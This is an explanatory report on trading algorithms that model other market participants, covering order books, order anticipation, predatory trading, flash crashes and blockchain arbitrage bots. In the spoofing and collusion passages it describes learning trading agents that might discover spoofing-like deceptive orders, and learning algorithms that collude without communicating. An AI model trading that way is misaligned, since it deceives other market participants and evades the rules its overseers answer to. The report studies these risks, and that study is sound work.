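# Trading algorithms that model other market participants, and the market damage done so far

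## How automated markets work and what trading agents do

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide on and place orders in financial markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a program sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. The definition excludes programs that only route orders or process them after the trade. A trading agent is a program that decides on and places orders without a person approving each one.

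Some trading programs only split a pension fund's sale into small pieces. Others learn their own strategies by trial and error, and some estimate what other participants hold or want and trade to profit from it. Many more only respond to prices, and since every order can move the price a little, an order from one program can prompt another to trade. Several times since 2010, prices have collapsed and recovered within minutes or hours, and most of the documented cases involved fairly simple algorithms.

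### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, sorted by price. Offers to buy are called bids and offers to sell are called asks. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody on the other side meets that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best offers in the book.

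Suppose the order book for one stock holds asks of 400 shares at $50.02 and 600 at $50.03, and the bids in the first two columns below. The best bid is $50.00 and the best ask is $50.02, so the spread, the gap between them, is two cents. A market order to sell 2,500 shares then arrives.

| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares the order sells | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 300 | 300 | $15,000 |
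| $49.99 | 500 | 500 | $24,995 |
| $49.97 | 700 | 700 | $34,979 |
| $49.90 | 500 | 500 | $24,950 |
| $49.50 | 1,000 | 500 | $24,750 |

The seller receives $124,674, or about $49.87 a share. If the best bid had been deep enough to fill the whole order, the seller would have received $125,000. The $326 difference is the cost of price impact, the change in price that an order itself causes. After the order, the best bid is $49.50 and the spread is 52 cents. A seller who had set a limit of $49.97 would have sold only 1,500 shares, and the other 1,000 would now be in the book as the new best ask.

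Whether the price recovers depends on why other traders think the seller sold. If they think the seller just needed cash, new bids near $50.00 should soon arrive. If they suspect the seller has bad news about the company, they may leave the price where it is. Nobody can be sure at the time of the trade how much of the impact will fade.

Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much, and it has no single measure. *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026*, from the Australian markets regulator ASIC, reports an average of A$718,000 in orders at the best bid and ask for the 200 most traded securities, up from A$507,000 a quarter earlier. Over the same period, the quoted spread on those securities widened from 9.45 to 11.00 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). So the market became deeper, but trading small amounts at the quoted prices became more expensive.

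The public book is also only part of the market. *Less than a third of UK share trading* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a finding by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, that central limit order books carried 27% of the value of UK equity trading in October 2026. For European equities, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, puts on-book trading at around 75–80% of volume between 2022 and 2025. Part of this gap is probably due to the regulators defining the category differently. The remaining trades happen through channels such as auctions, venues that hide their orders, or deals struck directly between firms, so a program that reads only the public book gets an incomplete picture of supply and demand.

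Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who quote prices for both buying and selling and earn the difference. A market maker who buys 300 shares at $50.00 and sells them at $50.02 earns $6. But if the 300-share bid at the top of the example book belonged to a market maker, that trader would be down $150 a moment after the large order, because the best remaining bid is $49.50. That loss equals the profit from 25 such purchases and sales. Market makers therefore lower or withdraw their bids when they suspect that a large seller is at work, which can remove liquidity when someone needs it.

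### Kinds of trading algorithm

An execution algorithm splits up a large order that someone has already decided to place, using forecasts of price and trading volume to set the size and timing of each piece. In the example, ten sales of 250 shares, each sent after new bids had refilled the top of the book, would have fetched the full $125,000. However, the price could fall for some other reason between sales. A common design aims for the day's volume-weighted average price. If a tenth of the day's trading usually happens in the first half-hour, the program sells about a tenth of the order then. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body run by market participants, describes a version that uses machine learning for the forecasts but still uses ordinary rules to split and schedule the order. A related program, the smart order router, picks the venue for each piece.

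Market-making programs use the order book, recent trades and the firm's own holdings to set the prices and sizes they quote. A program that has bought too much lowers both its buying and selling prices, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. FMSB illustrates how a currency dealer might build such a program today, but doesn't document a real deployment. In its example, language models turn news and central bank texts into numerical signals. A second layer of models uses these signals to predict prices and client interest, and a third sets quotes and executes trades, partly by reinforcement learning. Automatic limits on price, size and position apply to every order before it goes out. The language models don't set quotes or execute trades directly because they are too slow.

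Arbitrage programs compare prices for the same asset, or closely related ones, in different places. They buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. If one exchange has an ask of $50.02 and another has a bid of $50.05, the program buys on the first and sells on the second, earning three cents a share before fees. These trades pull the two prices together, so a fall on one exchange soon spreads to the other.

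A momentum program uses little more than recent price changes. It is a positive-feedback trader, meaning that it buys because the price rose and sells because it fell, so its trades push the price further in the same direction.

People write the strategies for most such programs, but a reinforcement-learning agent develops its own by trying actions and coming to prefer those that brought more reward. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a common version that keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each market state and updates an entry after each experience. The agent usually takes the action with the highest expected payoff but sometimes tries another, and it does so less often as the entries become more reliable. The designer chooses what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what counts as reward, but may not foresee the resulting strategy.

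LLM agents use a large language model to make decisions, so they can work from text as well as prices. In the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded anything describes building one with an AI coding tool. It trades on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. The program takes in news feeds, web searches, Reddit and Twitter, estimates probabilities and looks for prices that seem wrong. It then sizes its positions with a standard betting formula and trades around the clock without supervision. The commentary gives no trading results, so it is evidence that an amateur can build such an agent quickly, but not that the agent makes money.

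### Reacting to prices and modelling other traders

A trading program whose only rule is to sell 100 shares whenever the price has fallen 1% in five minutes uses no information about who sold or why. Another program might detect sales of 250 shares at the same second of every minute, infer that an execution algorithm is probably at work with several thousand shares left to sell, and sell ahead of it in order to buy back at a lower price. This second program has an opponent model, which is an estimate of what another participant holds, wants or will do next.

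A program's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it has an opponent model. The currency dealer in FMSB's sketch predicts client interest with fairly standard statistics, and that prediction is an opponent model. A reinforcement-learning agent may have no such model. Its table may hold a high value for selling in a certain state because other traders tend to sell next, though no entry represents those traders. Goldstein separates "reactive" learners, which adjust to past outcomes, from agents that can plan, choosing an action by predicting the later states it leads to. Planning helps an agent exploit others, but an agent that plans using only future prices still has no estimate of any particular participant.

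An outsider would struggle to tell the two programs apart, since both sell as the market falls. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market players rely on which algorithms. To show that a crash involved a program that modelled other market participants, an investigator needs the firm's code or internal records, or at least order data that identify who sent each order.

### How common each kind is

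Official figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly count firms or profits, so they do not show how much trading each kind of algorithm does. The measured shares of trading are older and concern high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms trade within fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. CMS's *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) summarises an ESMA study of 100 stocks in May 2013, which put these firms' activity at 24% to 43% of value traded, depending on the method. For Australia, InvestorDaily's *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity* reports the regulator's figure of 27% of equity turnover in 2015. The Australian firms held shares for 52 minutes on average, so a brief holding can last much longer than a few seconds.

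According to figures from India's regulator, which Rangarajan reports in *Active derivatives traders fall 18% in FY26 to 8.75 million*, algorithmic entities made 99% of the gross profits that proprietary traders and foreign portfolio investors earned from equity derivatives in 2025–26. This is a share of those two professional groups' profits, and algorithms' share of trades could be quite different.

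The most detailed count for newer techniques comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. About 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions for people to decide on and carry out. Only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and rest on 105 full responses, which makes 2% about two firms.

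Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of respondents already used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, in some cases for trading-related work. The largest firms seem mostly cautious. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself.

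FMSB, writing from inside the industry, gives a similar account. Its members mostly use AI in components that feed forecasts or liquidity estimates into a larger system, and as far as it knows, generative AI is not trading directly in wholesale markets. FMSB speaks for the firms that run these systems and sees no clear need for separate AI rules, so its account is likely to be reassuring, but its members do know what they have deployed. ESMA (2026) refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading, which need not contradict FMSB, since AI can be widely used as a component and still rarely make the final decision.

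People also repeat estimates that can't be traced to a measurement. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) puts algorithmic trades at 60 to 70% of the total, citing only unnamed "estimates". The CNA commentary gives 70 to 80% for spot foreign exchange, also without a source, and says that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket are reportedly bots. Even if such figures are right, they count a pension fund's execution algorithm together with a program that picks its own trades. The commentary is more convincing when it objects that surveys of regulated firms miss private individuals who run agents from home, though the number of these individuals is unknown.

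### Spoofing, collusion and flash crashes

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In the example book, before the large sale, a trader who wants to buy cheaply might offer 5,000 shares at $50.03 without wanting to sell any. Programs that read the book register heavy supply, and market makers lower their quotes. The trader buys at $49.98 and cancels the offer. US commodities law has banned spoofing since 2010. The ban depends on the intent to cancel, because cancelling orders is routine. ASIC counted 8.7 orders for every trade in the June quarter of 2026.

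It is hard to apply a test of intent to a program that learns. FMSB suggests that an agent trained only to get good execution could discover that its real orders fill more easily when it places large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancels them. It could learn this without being told to deceive anyone and without an opponent model, because it would need only a record that the trick had worked. FMSB presents this as a conceptual possibility, not as something that has happened.

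Economists call it collusion when competitors hold back from competing and so earn more jointly than they otherwise would. Goldstein applies the idea to traders with private information about an asset's value. If each trades aggressively to profit at once, their trades move the price and reduce one another's profits; if all trade more gently, all earn more over time. Regulators have traditionally required evidence of explicit communication or intent, not just the collusive outcome, on the view that people can hardly sustain collusion without them. Goldstein doubts that this holds for learning algorithms, which in his simulations reach collusive profits without communicating.

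A flash crash is a large, fast price move that mostly reverses within minutes or hours and happens without news big enough to explain it. There is no agreed threshold for "large" or "fast". The reversal distinguishes a flash crash from an ordinary crash. US share prices also fell very quickly on 19 October 1987, but they took about two years to recover. The definition does not specify a cause. FMSB attributes the flash crashes so far to existing trading technology, not AI. But a program can model other traders without AI, so this attribution does not establish whether any of the programs involved did so.

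### Counting the damage

The simplest way to measure a crash is by how far the price fell, how long it took to reach the bottom and how long it took to return. In the example, the best bid fell by 1% in an instant. These figures can be used to compare crashes, but they do not show who lost money or how much.

Measuring sellers' losses in a crash requires looking at the trades. If P is a reference price, such as the price just before the crash, then someone who sold q shares at a lower price p lost q × (P − p). Adding this up over all such sales gives the sellers' total loss. With P at $50.00, the seller of the 2,500 shares lost $326. If the price recovers, the buyers gained the same amount, so most of the loss is a transfer between traders. The transfer can still do harm, depending on who loses. Many small investors leave stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once the price drops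 to a set level, and in a flash crash these sell near the bottom.

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made at prices far from earlier ones. The number of cancelled trades roughly indicates how much trading the exchange considered erroneous. Cancellation reverses the sellers' losses, but it can also create new ones. If a trader bought at the bottom and resold the shares a minute later, the exchange may cancel the purchase but not the resale, and the trader must then get the shares elsewhere. The most serious outcome is the failure of a firm whose losses exceed its capital, because its lenders and trading partners may then go unpaid.

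News reports usually give the fall in the market's total value instead. Goehmann writes that the crash of 6 May 2010 wiped nearly $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Such figures come from multiplying the fall in each share's price by the number of shares in existence, most of which nobody was selling. If the company in the example has 100 million shares, the fall from $50.00 to $49.50 "wipes out" $50 million, more than 150,000 times what the seller lost. If the price is back at $50.00 ten minutes later, people who held their shares throughout have lost nothing. A holder who had borrowed against the shares does lose money if the lender sold them during the fall, but the sum over trades already includes that loss.

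## How algorithms infer and exploit what other traders will do

The small orders that an execution algorithm sends leave a pattern in the record of trades, and other programs can look for that pattern and trade on it. Order anticipation means trading ahead of orders that one predicts others will place, so it requires at least a crude opponent model. Brokers have long been able to trade ahead of their clients more easily because they see their clients' orders, but the rules forbid them to trade on that knowledge. Those rules generally don't cover a program that infers the orders from public data.

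### Detecting a hidden seller

Suppose a program watches one stock and labels each trade by who started it. A trade is a sale if a seller accepted a standing bid, and a purchase if a buyer accepted a standing ask. Past data suggest that a large hidden seller is active 10% of the time. When one is active, 70% of trades are sales, compared with 50% otherwise. The program now observes ten trades, eight of which are sales.

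Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by how much likelier the evidence is with a seller than without one:

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.7⁸ × 0.3²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.111 × 5.31 ≈ 0.59

Odds of 0.59 to 1 equal a probability of about 37%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 stretches of ten trades, 100 have a large seller, and about 23 of those contain exactly eight sales. Of the 900 stretches without one, about 40 also contain eight sales, by chance. So a large seller is present in about 23 of the 63 stretches with eight sales. If the next ten trades also include eight sales, the probability rises to 76%, and a third such run raises it to 94%.

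The program doesn't need to wait that long. Suppose that selling now and buying back later earns four cents a share if the large seller exists, and loses two cents a share in spread and fees if it doesn't. The trade breaks even when the probability that the seller exists is one-third. At 37%, it earns about 0.2 cents a share on average, even though the program will be wrong more often than right.

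To decide how much to sell, the program also has to predict the orders still to come. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) covers 5,136 large orders in Swedish shares. Institutions filled the average order, worth $2.2 million, through 156 small trades over a little more than four hours. If a program detected a sell order like this after ten trades, more than nine-tenths of the order would remain. The program would sell at once, borrowing shares if it had none, let the institution's later orders push the price down, and then buy the shares back. It must buy before the price recovers if the institution is selling only to raise cash, but it can wait if the institution is selling on bad news.

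The example makes detection look too easy. In the Swedish data, the average order accounted for only 2.8% of the trades in the stock while it was running. If the remaining trades split evenly, a seller of that size raises the share of sales from 50% to about 51.4%. A program that only counted sales would need about 5,500 trades, on average, to raise its estimated probability that such a seller is present from 10% to 50%. The whole market made about that many trades while the average order was running, so the seller would have finished by then.

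Large orders also overlap. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 institutional orders in Finnish shares in 2007. While the average order was running, other large orders in the same direction made up 8.2% of market volume, and large orders in the opposite direction made up 17.3%. A burst of selling may therefore come from two funds at once, and one fund's heavy buying may hide another's heavy selling.

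A useful detector therefore needs more than a count of sales. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) found that past returns, imbalances between buy and sell trades, and imbalances in standing limit orders all helped predict large institutional trades in Canada. Regular timing or order sizes could reveal a careless execution algorithm much sooner. On some blockchains, bots can read other people's orders before those orders execute, so they don't need to infer them.

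### Predatory trading

Traders sometimes know that another trader has to sell. For example, a hedge fund that can't meet its lender's demand for more collateral must reduce its positions, and the lender may know exactly what those positions are. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) defines predatory trading as trading that causes or exploits another investor's need to reduce a position. The paper's model doesn't include algorithms, and the predatory traders in it could equally be people.

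The model contains a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors, such as pension funds. Each large trader can hold only a limited number of shares. The long-term investors buy more when the price falls but do not try to profit from short-term swings. Large traders can only trade so fast before they pay a penalty. At some moment one or more of them fall into distress and must sell everything, and the others know it. The price is

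p = µ − λ(S − X)

where µ is the expected final value of a share, S is the number of shares in existence, X is the number that the large traders hold between them, and λ is the amount by which the price moves for each share they buy or sell. The limit on holdings matters, because traders with unlimited money would simply buy until the price reached µ.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, µ is 140, S is 40 and λ is 1. Two large traders can each hold up to ten shares. Each starts with eight, so the initial price is 140 − (40 − 16) = 116. One trader then falls into distress and has to sell. The table compares the outcomes when the other trader waits for the sale to finish and when it preys on the seller. The figures for waiting, and the seller's proceeds, follow from the price formula.

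| Stage | Other trader waits | Other trader preys |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the sale | 116 | 116 |
| Price once the distressed trader has sold 8 shares | 108 | 100 |
| Price once the other trader has bought up to its limit of 10 | 110 | 110 |
| Distressed trader's total proceeds | 896 | 864 |

The predator sells its own eight shares at the same time and speed as the distressed trader, so both receive 108 a share on average. It then buys ten shares as the price climbs from 100 to 110. Its sales bring in 864 and its purchases cost 1,050, a net outlay of 186. If it had waited, it would have paid 218 for two extra shares and ended with the same ten. Preying saves it 32, the same amount the distressed trader loses. The long-term investors, as a group, buy and later resell at the same prices, so they neither gain nor lose.

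The price ends at 110 either way because the large traders end up holding ten shares between them. It overshoots to 100 because they briefly hold none. The predator keeps selling below 110, even though it knows the price will return there, because the distressed trader's remaining sales will push the price lower still. The predator sells its last share for 101 on average and can buy it back for 100.50.

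This profit comes entirely from the distressed trader's price impact. The predator's own sales push the price down and its purchases push it back up by the same steps, so it earns nothing from its own impact. Spoofers such as Navinder Sarao, whom US authorities prosecuted over his trading around the crash of 6 May 2010, instead try to profit from price moves that their false orders cause.

Being faster makes predation more profitable. If the predator in the example could sell its eight shares before the distressed trader began, the distressed trader would sell between 108 and 100 and receive only 832. The predator's gain would double to 64. Competition among predators works the other way, since each wants to buy back before the rest do. The price then overshoots by

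x̄ × D / (I − 1)

where x̄ is the most that each large trader can hold, I is the number of large traders and D is the number in distress. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare markets of 3, 9 and 27 large traders, a third of them in distress, and keep the total holdings and limits the same. The overshoot shrinks from about 3.3 to 0.8 to 0.3. Yet even with any number of predators, the distressed traders raise less than they would in a secret sale, because the price drops sooner and they sell most of their shares near the bottom.

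If the other traders have plenty of unused buying capacity, they compete for the shares and start buying at once instead of preying on a trader who has to sell. That trader would then benefit from announcing the sale, but announcing it in a market without spare capacity would attract predators. The seller may not know which kind of market it is in.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen offer mostly anecdotal evidence. *Business Week* reported in 2001 that Goldman Sachs and other firms that dealt with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had sold the assets the fund needed to sell in 1998. Goldman admitted selling but said that it had acted honourably and had no confidential information. Changes to the S&P index give better data. Since 1989 the index's publisher has announced them a week ahead, so anyone can predict that index funds will buy the shares that are joining. Lynch and Mendenhall, whose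 1997 study Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite, found that the price of these shares jumped on the announcement, kept rising until the shares joined the index, and then partly fell back. One would expect this pattern if traders bought ahead of the funds, and it predates high-frequency trading.

### Evidence from trading records

A predator has to know about the order from the start, whereas a trader who must first detect it can only join in later, which economists call back-running. In a model by Yang and Zhu, an investor with private information splits an order over two periods. A fast trader receives a noisy signal of the first part and trades in the same direction in the second period. Van Kervel and Menkveld describe the pattern each kind of behaviour should produce in the data when an institution is buying.

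| Behaviour | Early in the institution's order | Later | Price after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Sells to the institution | Buys the shares back | Falls back |
| Predatory trading | Buys alongside it | Sells to it | Falls back |
| Back-running | Is still learning about the order | Buys alongside it | Stays up |

*Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) reports that on the US exchange Nasdaq, high-frequency traders' aggressive purchases and sales, which trade immediately against standing orders, tend to come before those of other investors. Van Kervel and Menkveld, describing an earlier version of the study, give the horizon as the next 30 seconds. The effect is stronger when other investors find it harder to disguise their orders, and some high-frequency firms consistently predict other investors' orders better than the rest.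 Both findings fit anticipation better than the alternative explanation that fast traders only react sooner to the same news.

Van Kervel and Menkveld could follow individual orders from start to finish because four large institutions shared records of their trades in 30 Swedish shares from January 2011 to March 2013. The exchange published the names of the firms on each side of every trade, so the researchers could also track ten of Europe's largest high-frequency firms, which took part in almost a third of trades.

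When an institution began buying, these firms at first sold, as market makers do, and built up a short position of around $20,000. If the order lasted more than about seven hours of trading, they switched to buying alongside the institution, and their position eventually levelled off at around $300,000. They reversed in the same way when institutions sold. Only about 500 purchases (a sixth of the total) and 200 sales (a tenth) lasted long enough for this to happen.

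A program that only follows momentum would also buy alongside a large buyer, since the buyer pushes the price up. To test this explanation, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with another period in the same stock, with similar volume, returns, volatility and order imbalance, in which none of the four institutions was trading. In the periods matched to purchases, the high-frequency firms mostly kept trading against the price move. Their switch to the institution's side was therefore associated with the institution's presence, though the result was weaker for sales. Nobody inspected the firms' code, but reactions to price alone don't easily explain this difference, so some of the programs probably had opponent models.

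These models seem to have picked out particular orders. The firms traded most heavily alongside the orders that carried the most information, judged by how much of the price change lasted after the order ended. When their trading alongside an order was one standard deviation higher, the lasting price change averaged 15 basis points instead of 6. This fits back-running better than predation, in which the price change should reverse.

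The same difference in their trading was associated with an extra $4,480 in costs for the institution, slightly more than the average order's entire cost of $4,294, and an extra $850 in gross profit for the high-frequency firms. The $4,480 doesn't measure how much anticipation cost the institution, because an order based on better information moves the price more whether or not anyone joins in. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no causal claim. Other traders may also have joined in, and the data do not include the ten firms' trades on rival exchanges.

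Korajczyk and Murphy come closer to a causal estimate because they studied a rule change. On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders for each message they sent to an exchange. The fee fell most heavily on high-frequency traders, whose daily messages dropped by about 20%. Korajczyk and Murphy compared trading costs before and after the change, using records of about 1.2 million institutional trades between January 2012 and June 2013.

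The price impact of large institutional trades fell by about 15%, but the part of the cost that doesn't depend on a trade's size rose by about three basis points, probably because high-frequency traders widened their spreads to cover the fee. The two effects cancelled out for trades of about $2 million, where three basis points come to $600, so institutions making larger trades gained and those making smaller ones lost. Other events in the spring of 2012 could have contributed to these changes. However, price impact fell most, by about 28%, for institutions whose past trades had been the most profitable, the ones a back-runner would most want to follow.

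Some of the harm to large orders requires no opponent model. A market maker that has just sold shares to an institution wants to buy them back, so it competes with the institution for the remaining supply, even if it has no idea who the buyer was. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency traders reversed 21.6% of a moderate position within 15 minutes in ordinary conditions, and 32.4% when a large institutional trade was under way. They attribute the increase, which is a third of the 32.4%, to information that the traders inferred from the institution's orders. The other two-thirds is ordinary inventory management. The split relies on a statistical comparison, so it is a rough estimate of how much of the competition came from anticipation.

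### Market makers that learn about their rivals

A market maker needs to predict more than its clients' orders, because its profit also depends on what rival market makers charge. In many markets a dealer cannot see its rivals' quotes and learns only whether the client accepted its own. Suppose a dealer wins 90% of client trades when it quotes one cent away from the middle price, 70% at two cents and 20% at three cents. Its expected profits per request are 0.9, 1.4 and 0.6 cents a share, so quoting two cents away is the most profitable.

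A reinforcement-learning agent could reach that answer by storing the win rates, which amount to an estimate of its rivals' prices and are therefore an opponent model. Or it could store only the average profit from each quote. The two kinds of agent behave identically until their rivals change. If the rivals all widen their quotes by a cent, each agent starts winning 90% of trades at two cents. The agent with the opponent model can infer that the rivals have moved and raise its quote to three cents, where it would now earn 2.1 cents a share instead of 1.8. The agent that stores only average profits records a higher profit at two cents and keeps quoting that price until its occasional trials at three cents have replaced the old, low average for that quote.

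Ganesh and colleagues at JPMorgan used reinforcement learning to train a market maker in a simulated market with competing dealers (*Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, 2019). They report that it learned about its competitor's pricing policy, and also learned to quote unevenly on the two sides to control its holdings and to keep a positive holding when the price was trending upwards. This shows that a learning agent can adapt its prices to a rival without anyone programming in the rival's strategy. But a simulation provides little evidence of how well such an agent would do against real dealers, who would also adapt to it.

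Trading programs that model other participants can themselves be exploited. For example, spoofing can mislead a program that infers the presence of a large seller from the order book. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) presents simulations in which a spoofing agent could manipulate the price by exploiting traders that used a simple learning rule. A trader that ignored the order book would be immune to spoofing, but it would lose whatever true information the book contains. Institutions can also respond to detection by trading less. In the Swedish data, their share of trading volume fell by about half after the high-frequency firms had switched to trading in the same direction as them.

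### Whether anticipation makes prices more accurate

The usual defence of order anticipation is that it speeds up price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what people know. Suppose a fund's research suggests that a share trading at $50 is worth $51, and the fund spends a day buying it. If other programs detect the buying and join in, the price may reach $51 by noon. Anyone who sells that afternoon gets a fairer price. But the fund has bought fewer shares below $51 and earns less from its research. If it expects this to happen every time, it may stop doing the research, and the price will stay at $50.

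Both halves of this argument have some support. The Swedish high-frequency firms mostly joined orders whose effect on the price lasted, so they were at least pushing prices in the right direction. But the Canadian results suggest that the cost falls mainly on the best-informed institutions, whose research the market depends on. Korajczyk and Murphy also cite work by Weller that associates more algorithmic trading with less efficient prices, as one would expect if people gathered less information. Neither the Swedish nor the Canadian study measured how far funds cut back on research, so it remains unclear whether prices become more accurate overall.

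High-frequency trading also benefits small trades, and these benefits are easier to measure. The spread that retail investors paid rose by 0.9 basis points after the Canadian fee, according to a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan that Korajczyk and Murphy discuss. Anticipating large orders may even be part of why small trades are cheap. Van Kervel and Menkveld suggest that competing firms might accept losses when they first trade against institutions, because this helps them discover the long orders that they can later follow. The informed institutions would then be paying for better prices for everyone else. Many of the large orders probably come from pension and mutual funds that invest small savers' money, so this isn't simply a transfer from the rich to the poor.

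In *Large Orders in Small Markets*, Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang model a large seller who has no private information and faces competing market makers. The market makers always gain from the large order, but smaller investors gain only if the seller trades intensively enough.

The price-discovery defence fails for predatory trading. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the predator knows that the seller is in distress but knows nothing new about the asset's value. By trading on that knowledge, it drives the price down to 100, when the price would otherwise never have fallen below 108. In their model, the fall can also push other traders into distress, because a trader whose wealth drops below a minimum must sell too, and its sales then threaten the next. A predator may therefore profit by causing a rival's distress as well as by exploiting distress that already exists.

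The Swedish and Canadian studies measured costs in basis points, mostly in ordinary trading, and do not link order anticipation to any flash crash. Their records end in 2013, so they can't establish how today's programs with machine-learning components behave. They do make it plausible that some high-frequency programs were detecting and following other traders' orders more than a decade ago, with fairly modest gains and somewhat larger costs for the institutions they followed.

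## How algorithms search for profitable sequences of trades

It often takes more than one trade to profit from predicting a price or another trader's order. The predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example gained only because it sold first and bought later. A program can search for such a sequence by generating candidates, predicting where each would lead and picking the best. Arbitrage is the simplest case, because the sequence ends in the asset it began with.

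### Cycles of exchange rates

Suppose a trader starts with 1 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The trader sells it on one exchange for 2,000 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. On a second exchange, the trader swaps the USDC for 100 units of a third token, at 0.05 units per USDC. The trader then sells those units on a third exchange at 0.0102 ETH each and receives 1.02 ETH. The cycle is profitable because the product of the three rates, 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.0102 = 1.02, is greater than one.

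Checking one cycle is easy, but if every pair among 25 assets trades somewhere, there are 4,600 possible cycles of three assets and almost 1.3 million of five. Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, avoided checking each cycle by replacing every rate with its negative logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a product above one becomes a sum below zero. In the example, the three values are −7.601, 2.996 and 4.585, which add up to −0.020. Standard algorithms for finding the shortest route through a network can also detect a loop whose total length is negative, and here any such loop is an arbitrage opportunity.

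A program like this uses only prices. It does not model other market participants, and it works the same way regardless of who caused the mispricing.

### Predicting the effect of each trade

Quoted rates hold only for very small trades, since larger ones move the price. Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Traders deal instead with a pool of two assets that investors have deposited, and a formula sets the price. Under the most common formula, the constant-product rule, the amounts in the pool satisfy

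x × y = (x + Δx) × (y − Δy)

where x and y are the amounts of the two assets before the trade, Δx is what the trader pays in and Δy is what the trader takes out. The more a trader buys at once, the worse the average price.

Suppose one pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so ETH costs about 2,000 USDC there. Another holds 1,000 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC, so ETH costs about 2,100 USDC. A program can buy ETH from the first pool and sell it to the second. Without fees, the results are as follows.

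| USDC spent in the cheaper pool | USDC received from the dearer pool | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,396 | 396 |
| 25,000 | 25,610 | 610 |
| 40,000 | 40,385 | 385 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 95,455 | −4,545 |

A program that used only the 5% gap between the starting prices would predict a profit of 5,000 USDC from trading 100,000 USDC, but the trade would lose 4,545 USDC. The search therefore needs a model of how the market responds to trades, here the constant-product rule. In a simple form of planning, the program uses this rule to simulate the outcome of each candidate amount and selects the most profitable amount, about 24,700 USDC.

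Zhou and colleagues built a tool that looked for a profitable loop of trades, raised the amount traded until revenue stopped growing, made the trade, updated the prices and looked again. Taking each profit as soon as it is found is fast, but it can eliminate a larger one. In one block of transactions, the tool took a profit of 0.11 ETH, which eliminated another opportunity worth 0.20 ETH.

Their other tool compared whole sequences. It used a theorem prover, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The conditions described how each action changes the pools and required the trader to finish with more ETH than at the start. The researchers supplied 96 possible actions on three platforms, which can form about 7.4 billion sequences of two to five actions. Rules of thumb, such as never reversing a trade immediately after making it, cut these to 600. The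 search would have been impractical without these rules, but they may also have excluded some profitable sequences.

Zhou and colleagues tested both tools on 150 days of Ethereum records from December 2019 to May 2020. The loop-finding tool would have brought in 4,103 ETH, then worth $1.64 million, and the theorem prover 1,552 ETH, or $0.62 million. Each needed about six seconds per search, less than half the time between blocks. Nobody earned this money, and the test assumed that other traders would not react. The theorem prover's imperfect model of the market predicted 3,577 ETH of revenue, more than twice what the trades produced when the researchers ran them on a copy of the blockchain.

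### Bots that read pending orders

On a stock exchange, a program has to estimate much of what it needs for such a simulation, because some orders are hidden, other traders respond in ways that are hard to predict, and the second half of a trade may fail. In the earlier example, the program buys a share at $50.02 on one exchange and sells it at $50.05 on another. If there is a 30% chance that the higher bid disappears first and the program has to sell at $49.98, the expected profit falls from 3 cents to 0.9 cents.

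Public blockchains remove a lot of this uncertainty. On Ethereum, a transaction usually waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a block producer includes it in the next block, about 12 to 15 seconds after the last one. Anyone who runs the network's software can read the waiting transactions and simulate their effects. A bot can also combine several trades into a single transaction that executes completely or not at all, so if the last trade fails, the bot loses only its fee. This all-or-nothing execution also makes flash loans possible, which a bot borrows and repays within one transaction, so it needs little money of its own. With flash loans, the strategies that Zhou and colleagues found needed less than 1 ETH of starting capital.

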